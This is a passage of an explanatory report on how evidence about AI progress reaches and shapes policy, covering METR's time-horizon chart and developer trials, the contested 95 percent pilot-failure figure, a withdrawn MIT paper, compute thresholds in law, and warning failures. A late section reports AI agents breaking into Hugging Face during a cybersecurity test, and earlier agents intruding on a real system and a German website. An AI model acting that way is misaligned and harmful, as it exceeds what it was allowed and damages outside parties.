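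METR's own staff did much of the correcting. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways". The magazine's article, published in February 2026, called the graph the most misunderstood in AI, and METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, suggested that a measure which becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision". The corrections seem to have reached fewer people than the chart did. Coast FM's story appeared almost three weeks after the magazine's, and the panic over Mythos came two months after Thompson's essay.

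Some critics went too far in the other direction. Marcus and Davis argued in 2025 that the chart's vertical axis made so little sense that nobody could use it to make predictions. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 1.7 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to about 11 hours by November 2026, and METR's estimate for that month was about 40 hours. The human times behind the 40-hour figure are estimates, but an official who had extended the line would have been much closer to the truth about software than one who had ignored it.

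### A narrow result made general: the 2025 developer trial

METR also produced the result that sceptics of AI quote most often. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They recorded how long each task took.

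The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Instead, they took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine learning specialists a cut of 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues found that some likely causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting. The programmers already knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute, and the projects were large, with strict standards. The blogger lmorchard, whose own experience of AI programming contradicted the result, quoted METR's request that readers avoid "overgeneralizing" from it.

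Reuters respected the request with the headline *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds*. A day later The Register ran the story as *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, which applies the finding to developers in general. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus (2025) called the result a serious blow to AI's main use "IF this is a general, replicable finding", and reprinted METR's caveats. According to The New York Times, however, sceptics treated the trial as proof that the boom in AI programming was mostly hype.

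METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It had trouble finding people who would work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers less willing to accept this restriction.

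Held-back tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR (2026) reported in February that the original programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less time, and the interval again included zero. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

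People then repeated this hedged result in at least three versions. Posts online announced an 18 percent boost to productivity. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected them, pointing out that METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable estimate. The New York Times reported that METR now estimated the real effect as "probably a speedup of about 20%". That is close to METR's figure for the original programmers, but the report left out the selection problem, the much smaller figure for everyone else and both intervals.

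The third version reversed the result. In *Vibe Coding*, a long review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) wrote that the follow-up had left the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged". Their table lists the first trial as −19 percent, marked as a slowdown, and the second as −18 percent. But METR's own figures were +19 and −18, because it reports changes in time, so a minus sign means that people were faster. Michels and colleagues appear to have read a possible speedup as a second slowdown. Their review ranks METR's trials among the strongest evidence in the field.

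A writer who reads a source correctly will still be slightly wrong if they report a percentage change in time as the same percentage change in output. Someone who needs 18 percent less time for each task completes about 22 percent more tasks in an hour, because 1 divided by 0.82 is 1.22. A programmer who takes 19 percent longer for each task completes about 16 percent fewer.

Surveys are a poor replacement for the trial METR could no longer run. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different quantities, so their results don't strictly conflict. But METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could check the finished work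 of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### A weak figure made a headline: the 95 percent claim

A misleading number from *The GenAI Divide*, a report on AI in business by NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, spread widely in 2025. On 18 August Fortune ran the number in a headline, announcing that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (Estrada 2025, *MIT report*). Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, named the report as one supposed reason for the fall. The other was a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a bubble in AI start-ups, so nobody can say how much of the fall the report caused.

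The 95 percent figure has very little support. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read the report several times and could not work out where the figure came from. The closest statement he found was that 5 percent of "custom enterprise AI tools" had been successfully implemented. That category excludes general tools such as ChatGPT, which had a 40 percent rate of successful implementation in the same report.

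To count as a success in the report, a tool also had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool with a modest benefit counted as a failure. Journalists changed this definition as they repeated the figure. Estrada wrote that 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, and Kahn wrote that 95 percent produced no discernible savings or profit. By Kahn's definition, unlike the report's, a pilot that saved a company a little money would be a success.

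Raynovich adds that the report never explains what the 5 percent is a percentage of. Its chart appears to show that about 20 percent of companies had piloted a custom tool. If the 5 percent also refers to all companies, then a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded and 75 percent failed. If it refers only to companies that ran a pilot, 95 percent failed. The report did not contain enough data to determine which reading is correct. The sample size is also unclear, since Raynovich mentions 52 interviews and Estrada mentions 150.

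NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it might gain if companies decided that their current AI tools were failing. Kahn raised this possibility but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. Raynovich's evidence against the report comes from a database of successful AI projects that his firm compiles, and he admits that the selection is biased.

Werbach called on the project to release its data or retract the report. The claim kept circulating, and in February 2026 Wiblin (2026) devoted a podcast episode to how a barely scrutinised report with MIT's name on it had moved markets. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, set the 95 percent beside an equally popular number from the other side, a Wharton report from October in which 75 percent of companies were already seeing a positive return on generative AI. The two figures don't directly contradict each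 other, because a company can earn a small return overall while most of its custom tools miss a high target. But someone arguing either that AI is failing or that it is profitable can cite a figure from a business school.

### An unsound source: the materials discovery paper

MIT's name also helped a paper that turned out to be much worse. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists looking for new materials. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, that the best scientists gained the most, and that many scientists enjoyed their work less.

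The paper reported the evidence people wanted, a large experiment inside a real company with results on discovery and jobs. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, and his MIT colleague David Autor praised it. The Wall Street Journal and the news section of Nature reported its findings.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them on to the university. MIT held a confidential inquiry. In May it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public server where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. MIT did not say exactly what was wrong, citing student privacy.

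A journalist could have reported every number in this paper accurately, with all its qualifications, and still have misled the public. The warning signs were that a single author had obtained remarkable data from a company he did not name, and that no other researcher had published an analysis of the data. None of this proves that a study is unsound, since companies often demand secrecy. But a scout could have said that no outsider had checked the result, and could have asked a materials scientist whether the numbers were plausible, which is roughly how the problem came to light.

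### A claim ahead of its check: the Erdős announcement

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of math problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, but by then leading researchers at rival companies had mocked OpenAI for it.

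The correction came quickly because Bloom, the one person who knew exactly what the label meant, was reading the same social network. Asking him before the announcement would have prevented the error. The work was still useful, since a specialist can take days to find an old proof that uses different terminology. OpenAI could have accurately announced it as a successful literature search.

### Errors that make AI look weaker

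People who remember the October announcement may be slow to believe the next one. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. But a reader could easily have assumed that the model had found another old paper, because both announcements involved OpenAI and Erdős.

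A rough calculation shows how much the check should matter. Suppose a scout distrusts OpenAI so much that they give such an announcement a 10 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that outside specialists would almost always approve a correct proof and would approve a wrong one only one time in 50. Their approval would multiply the odds by about 50, making them 50 to 9, or a probability of about 85 percent. So a scout who distrusts a company because of its record has good reason to wait for the check, but should still take the result into account.

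General charges of hype have the same weakness. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made such a charge in September 2026. In the following ten weeks, AI models refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, solved hundreds of other open problems and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An official who had concluded from the charge that AI could do no serious mathematics would have been badly wrong by the end of November. The charge may still be a fair description of much of the industry's advertising.

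Old results can mislead when they are reported as current. The programmers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 models. Someone who cites the 19 percent slowdown in December 2026 as a fact about AI programming is describing tools that developers replaced long ago, and METR itself had changed its mind by February of that year. In a 2025 essay, Marcus and Davis mocked the forecasts by pointing to AI's trouble with marking each letter *r* in "strawberry". The failure was real, but it was a poor guide to what the same technology would do in harder fields eighteen months later.

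Outdated figures can also make AI look better than it is. Michels and colleagues trace the most repeated number in their collection, a 55 percent gain in speed, to an experiment that GitHub ran on its own product in 2022. In it, 95 programmers each built a simple web server, which took about two hours. A later experiment with 4,867 programmers at three organisations found a 26 percent increase in tasks completed each week. Michels and colleagues also found that the boldest claims about productivity tend to have the weakest evidence. Some don't concern productivity. Google's statement that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, for example, doesn't measure how much more its programmers achieve.

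### Experiments on stating uncertainty

Scouts might leave out ranges and doubts because they fear that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC's news website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, either with no mention of uncertainty, with a numerical range, or with a phrase warning that the true figure could be higher or lower.

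Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed in words or as a range. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A scout who gives a range therefore appears to lose little trust, perhaps because readers take it as a sign that someone has measured the uncertainty.

The experiments tested members of the public, and ministers may react differently. Ranges in AI can also be far wider than those for official statistics. For example, the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 11 times the lower end. A minister might reasonably ask what use such a number is. The scout would need to answer that METR knows the trend much better than any single point on it, which is worth explaining even if the minister doesn't ask.

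Words for probability are easily misread. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives such words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, and "very unlikely" at most 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the words were meant to convey. Their answers were too close to 50 percent and varied widely. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and worked better than letting them look it up in a table. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries.

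Reports on AI risk rarely define their probability terms. METR judged that Anthropic's models were "very unlikely" to cause a catastrophe. On the climate panel's scale, that could mean 9 percent, which would alarm most ministers, or one in a million. If Budescu's readers are typical, some officials would assume more than 9 percent. A scout who can't defend an exact number can still write "very unlikely (below 1 percent)" or say that the source gave no number.

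### What to put in a chart or a one-page brief

People share charts without the articles they came from, so the most important qualifications belong in the chart itself. METR's chart would be harder to misread under a title such as "Software tasks that the best AI models complete half the time, by how long they take skilled people". A second line for 80 percent success would show how much the task length depends on the success rate. The image also needs the date of its latest update, because people keep sharing old copies.

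In a one-page brief, the same information can go into short statements next to the main figure. For METR's first developer trial, they might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The result, in words | Programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI |
| The range | From 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Who and what | 16 experienced programmers, 246 tasks in large projects they knew well |
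| When, and with which AI | February to June 2025, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Who did the study | METR, a nonprofit that gets free computing credits from AI companies |
| What it leaves open | Beginners, new projects and later models |
| Newer evidence | By February 2026 AI was probably helping, but METR could not reliably measure how much |

The wording "took longer" is safer than a negative number, because a minus sign can be dropped when the result is repeated. Percentages also need their base and the definition of success beside them. By this standard the 95 percent claim could not appear in a brief, because a scout could not say what it is 95 percent of.

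A brief should also say plainly who has checked the result, such as "nine outside mathematicians have verified the proof" or "nobody outside the company has seen the data". If a claim is only hours old, the scout can tell the official who will check it and when. Waiting does little harm when no decision depends on the answer that week, as with the Erdős problems. But a scout may have to pass on a report of a dangerous new hacking ability the same day, labeled as unchecked.

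Sources change after scouts have used them. Michels and colleagues archive posts and company web pages in their original form because authors revise or delete them, as Weil did. A scout also needs a list of who received each brief. When MIT disowned the materials paper, anyone who had briefed a minister on it needed to send that minister a correction, because the minister would probably not have seen a note on the scout's website.

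## What decision-makers do with the evidence

A minister can receive an accurate brief and do nothing about it. Claims that a scout has "influence" usually mix up three outcomes: officials read or heard the evidence, the evidence changed what they expect, or it changed a law, budget or procedure. Scouts mostly report how many people they reached, because that is easy to count. The best evidence on how often officials act on what they read or hear comes from experiments in other areas of policy.

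### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, traced evidence from a meeting to a policy. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors in their sample attended a convention in Brasília for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue, and did not invite the other 937. At the session, a local instructor explained that reminder letters to taxpayers had increased payment in several randomised trials, showed a sample letter, took questions and handed out a short brief.

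Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent had attended the session. In the uninvited group, 31.7 percent of municipalities used reminders. Attending raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

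The 10-point effect applies only to mayors who attended. Out of 100 invited mayors, about 38 heard the evidence and about 4 adopted a policy they would not otherwise have had. Most of those who attended either already used reminders or never started.

The session also changed beliefs. The instructor had told the mayors that letters raise tax compliance by about 12 percent. When interviewers asked officials what effect they would expect, the uninvited group's answers were off by an average of 7 points. A mayor's attendance reduced the error by 1.4 points. Tax officials' answers improved too, presumably because the mayors had passed on what they learned.

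This is encouraging for scouts, because a single short meeting still had a measurable effect more than a year later. But Hjort and colleagues had deliberately chosen an easy case. Letters are cheap and uncontroversial, the mayors already wanted more revenue, and an organisation they trusted hosted the session. The researchers also could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

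The mayors learned about a tested remedy, but an AI scout usually reports a development in AI. An official who hears that AI can complete ever longer tasks does not learn from this whether audits or licences would help. A figure for what AI can do would also be long out of date after 15 months, whereas a reminder letter probably works as well then as it did at the start.

### How officials weigh a result

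In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town, and then showed many of them the result of a study. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the study's result, and they gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimate.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at the errors people make. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, but only 21 percent were policymakers and the rest were researchers and aid staff. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, and then assigned probabilities again.

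The participants changed their expectations more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculated how this would affect a participant's expectations over six typical studies. The participant would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, while someone who weighed the same studies correctly would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too sure, with a 95 percent range of 2.2 points instead of 3.2. The evidence that participants neglected the intervals is weaker than the evidence that they tilted towards good news, because the neglect was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. The tilt may not be general, because the Brazilian officials showed no clear sign of it.

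What counts as good news about AI depends on the official's job. A finance minister who hopes to save money may welcome a longer time horizon that alarms a security minister. It would be a more serious problem for scouts if officials ignored confidence intervals. Earlier experiments found that readers trust a number almost as much when it comes with a range, but Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that officials may accept the range and then ignore it. Vivalt and Coville also found that people took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent intervals. A scout who reports METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore add that METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer.

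Decision-makers can also give too much weight to sample size. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in US states and school districts preferred larger studies, and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. An official with the same preferences would prefer METR's survey of 349 technical workers to its randomised trial with 16 programmers, although the trial was much better evidence of how AI affected the programmers' speed.

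Officials can also understand a result and still respond weakly to its size. Toma and Bell (2022) measured this in a survey experiment, reported in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*. The participants were 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each read descriptions of six invented programmes, which differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they improved the final outcome or only a step towards it. They then gave the highest cost at which they would support each programme.

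The result is an elasticity, which describes how strongly the value officials place on a programme responds to its impact. If *m* is the impact in person-years and *e* is the elasticity, that value grows in proportion to *m* to the power *e*. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the impact would be worth ten times the money. Toma and Bell measured 0.33, which means that ten times the impact was worth only about 2.1 times the money.

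Two simple aids made officials' valuations more responsive to impact. Showing two programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so officials valued ten times the impact at about 3.9 times as much money. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person raised it by 0.20. The calculator used only numbers the officials already had, so at least part of the weak response arose because the sums were difficult. Some of it may have been a real preference, since an official can gain from launching a programme whatever its size.

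Scouts can easily copy the side-by-side layout, for example by printing a model's hacking score next to last year's best score on the same test. The calculator is harder to copy because it requires knowing how many people are affected and for how long, and scouts have few such figures for AI.

### Why leaders ignore correct warnings

To heed a warning, an official has to act before anything has happened. Scholars of military surprise have studied why warnings so often fail, starting with Wohlstetter (1962) in *Pearl Harbor*. In 1941, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and predicted most of Japan's diplomatic and military moves. But different agencies held different pieces of the evidence, and the pattern is obvious only in hindsight. Some signals of the attack got lost in noise, meaning evidence that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance into Siberia. Bureaucracy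 delayed other signals, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed them.

Information about AI is similarly scattered among developers, officials who receive classified briefings, and outside reviewers such as METR. A scout who combines what is public can still miss a fact needed to understand the rest.

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that collecting all the evidence would not be enough, because the major intelligence failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He argued that reorganising the agencies could not prevent this. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research by Borer, Twining and Burkett on three cases in which US intelligence gave clear warning: the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise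 the warnings because the warnings did not fit the policies they were pursuing.

Leaders also wait for certainty. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, where he says people cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes judging a warning separately on its analysis, its communication and decision-makers' willingness to listen, because success in one does not guarantee success in the others. This is fairer to scouts than a single verdict. They control the analysis and part of the communication, but they can do little about a minister who has already promised the opposite policy.

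The military cases are also biased, because historians study surprises that happened. They find the correct warnings that leaders ignored and seldom count the wrong ones that leaders were right to ignore. Betts repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 who told worried colleagues every year that there would be no war. He said he had been wrong only twice. That is a success rate of about 96 percent, but he was wrong in the years the two world wars began.

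### The cost of false alarms

A scout can avoid the researcher's mistake by raising the alarm more often, but rare events make most alarms false. Suppose that a serious development occurs in 5 percent of quarters. The scout catches 80 percent of these developments, and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

| | Serious development | No serious development | Total |
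|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are true. A minister who serves for four years would receive about two alarms, and the chance that both are false is about 50 percent. The scout is still good, because an alarm raises the probability of a serious development from 5 to 30 percent, and silence lowers it to about 1 percent.

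If a second scout with the same record also raised the alarm, the probability would rise to 77 percent. That assumes the two scouts make their errors independently, which may not hold because many AI scouts use the same data. A small check, such as a week of testing, would help a department decide whether a single alarm warrants further action.

A scout who raises a false alarm can lose the trust needed for the next warning. Israel's military command thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Betts got this account from Michael Handel, who had written a study of the war.

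A warning can also look false because it worked. If an attacker learns that the defenders are ready and cancels the attack, the prediction of an attack turns out wrong. Similarly, a developer might fix a dangerous flaw after a scout reports it, and the minister would see only that nothing happened. Scouts should therefore record what people did after each alarm, as well as whether the danger appeared.

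In research on natural hazards, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. However, when a hazard has a high proportion of false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting early action. If 70 percent of a scout's alarms are false, the scout should tell the minister so beforehand and explain each false alarm afterwards.

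### Training compute in EU and US law

At least one quantity that scouts track, training compute, has become part of the law. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch was among the first to monitor its growth systematically. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act then set a lower threshold of 10²⁵, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk.

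The executive order also covered cloud companies with computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the EU threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in about 12 days.

Compute suits legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends it as a trigger that picks out models for closer scrutiny, not as a measure of how dangerous they are. Published estimates also let legislators see roughly which models a given threshold would cover. It is therefore plausible that scouts' data helped bring about the thresholds, but the order of events does not prove it, since developers and officials could have chosen compute for their own reasons.

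Epoch's role is easier to document after the EU set its threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) used Epoch's data to list the models above 10²⁵ in July 2024. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially been reported as above the threshold, and a few others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, were estimated to be above it. A year later the European Commission published its own report on applying the threshold, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). One of its four authors was Jaime Sevilla, whom Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) names as its director, so a scout was helping the regulator interpret a rule that depended on the kind of data Epoch collects.

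Critics soon pointed out that a fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers build bigger ones. Epoch AI counts xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶, and expects about 30 such models by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The AI Act allows changes to the threshold but contains no formula for making them. Legislators could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run to date, which would keep the number of covered models steadier but make the law depend even more on someone's estimate of that run.

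Another objection is that developers can get more out of a model after training. A model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when people use it. That is a tenth of the EU threshold, and neither the AI Act nor the executive order counts the extra computation.

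The rules also differ on what counts as training. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for particular tasks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the executive order did not mention fine-tuning, so it was unclear whether it counted. The AI Act probably does count it, because its introductory text lists it among the included activities.

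The hardest problem is verifying the compute that developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regulator has an independent technical means of doing so. Outside estimates are a weak substitute. To find undisclosed models above the 10²⁵ threshold, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as high on tests as the weakest models known to be above it. This is a reasonable way to search, but the law uses compute to predict capability, while Epoch used capability to decide which models' compute to examine. The search could easily miss a model that used a great deal of compute and scored poorly.

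A compute trigger can still work despite these objections, provided that officials can also use other evidence. The AI Act allows this, and compute is just the most concrete of its tests. In the United States, politics mattered more than any technical flaw. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, a month before Grok-3 appeared. California later used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53.

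### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. US lawmakers proposed bills within days.

Earlier monitoring had covered part of the danger. The UK AI Security Institute's report of December 2025 and the developers' classified briefings to congressional staff in April 2026 both described models' growing skill at hacking. Legislators who followed the subject could have known that AI was capable of such an attack.

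They had much less reason to expect that agents would attack an outside company during a developer's own test. Claude had broken into a real computer system in January, and OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May, but the public didn't learn of either until September. Scouts had measured the capability well, but the most useful evidence about how agents behaved was inside the companies. In Wohlstetter's terms, the signals existed but had not reached the people who could have combined them.

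The timing suggests that the break-in prompted the bills, since the British report had already been public for seven months by then. Earlier monitoring could still have shaped the bills' contents, because someone who has to draft a bill in a few days will borrow existing definitions and duties. Those might come from a scout's report, a state law or a company's lobbyist.

A researcher could find out whether scouts' reports influenced the bills by comparing the bills with drafts and reports from before July, and by asking the aides who wrote the bills what they had read. A figure or definition that appears first in a scout's report and then in a bill would be good evidence of influence, but a general reference to the dangers of AI hacking would be very weak evidence, because newspaper readers already knew of them by then.

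### What would show that a scout changed a policy

Epoch AI offers testimonials as well as audience figures, and the clearest examples of use in decisions come from its funders, not from governments. Coefficient Giving uses Epoch's work to plan grants. A research scientist at Google DeepMind wrote that the company uses the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index to understand its internal models, which supports "a wide variety of decision-making". Both organisations are less neutral witnesses because they pay Epoch, but their payments also suggest that they wanted the answers. ALPAC and Lighthill likewise reported to bodies that had asked for advice and controlled the money, and officials are probably much less likely to act on advice they did not ask for.

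ControlAI claims a more direct result, saying that one in three of the UK politicians it briefed signed on as public supporters. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have signed after an email or with no contact at all. Signing also means taking a public position, which goes further than a change of belief but doesn't change the law.

ControlAI or a neutral scout could test the effect of its briefings by copying the Brazilian design. It would invite a random half of the 650 members of the House of Commons and compare the two halves a year later. The comparison has to include the invited MPs who never came, because those who attend are more likely to be sympathetic already.

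Such a trial could easily detect an effect as large as the one ControlAI reports. If 38 percent of the invited MPs came, a third of those signed and almost nobody else did, the signing rates in the two halves would differ by about 13 percentage points, and chance would typically account for only about 2. An effect on policy would be much harder to detect. If a briefing changed what MPs did about as much as the Brazilian session changed what mayors did, from a similar starting level, the halves would differ by about 4 points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference nearly that large. Brazil has thousands of mayors who can each adopt a policy, but the House of Commons passes one law for everybody, so evidence about laws will usually have to come from dated drafts and interviews with the people who wrote them.
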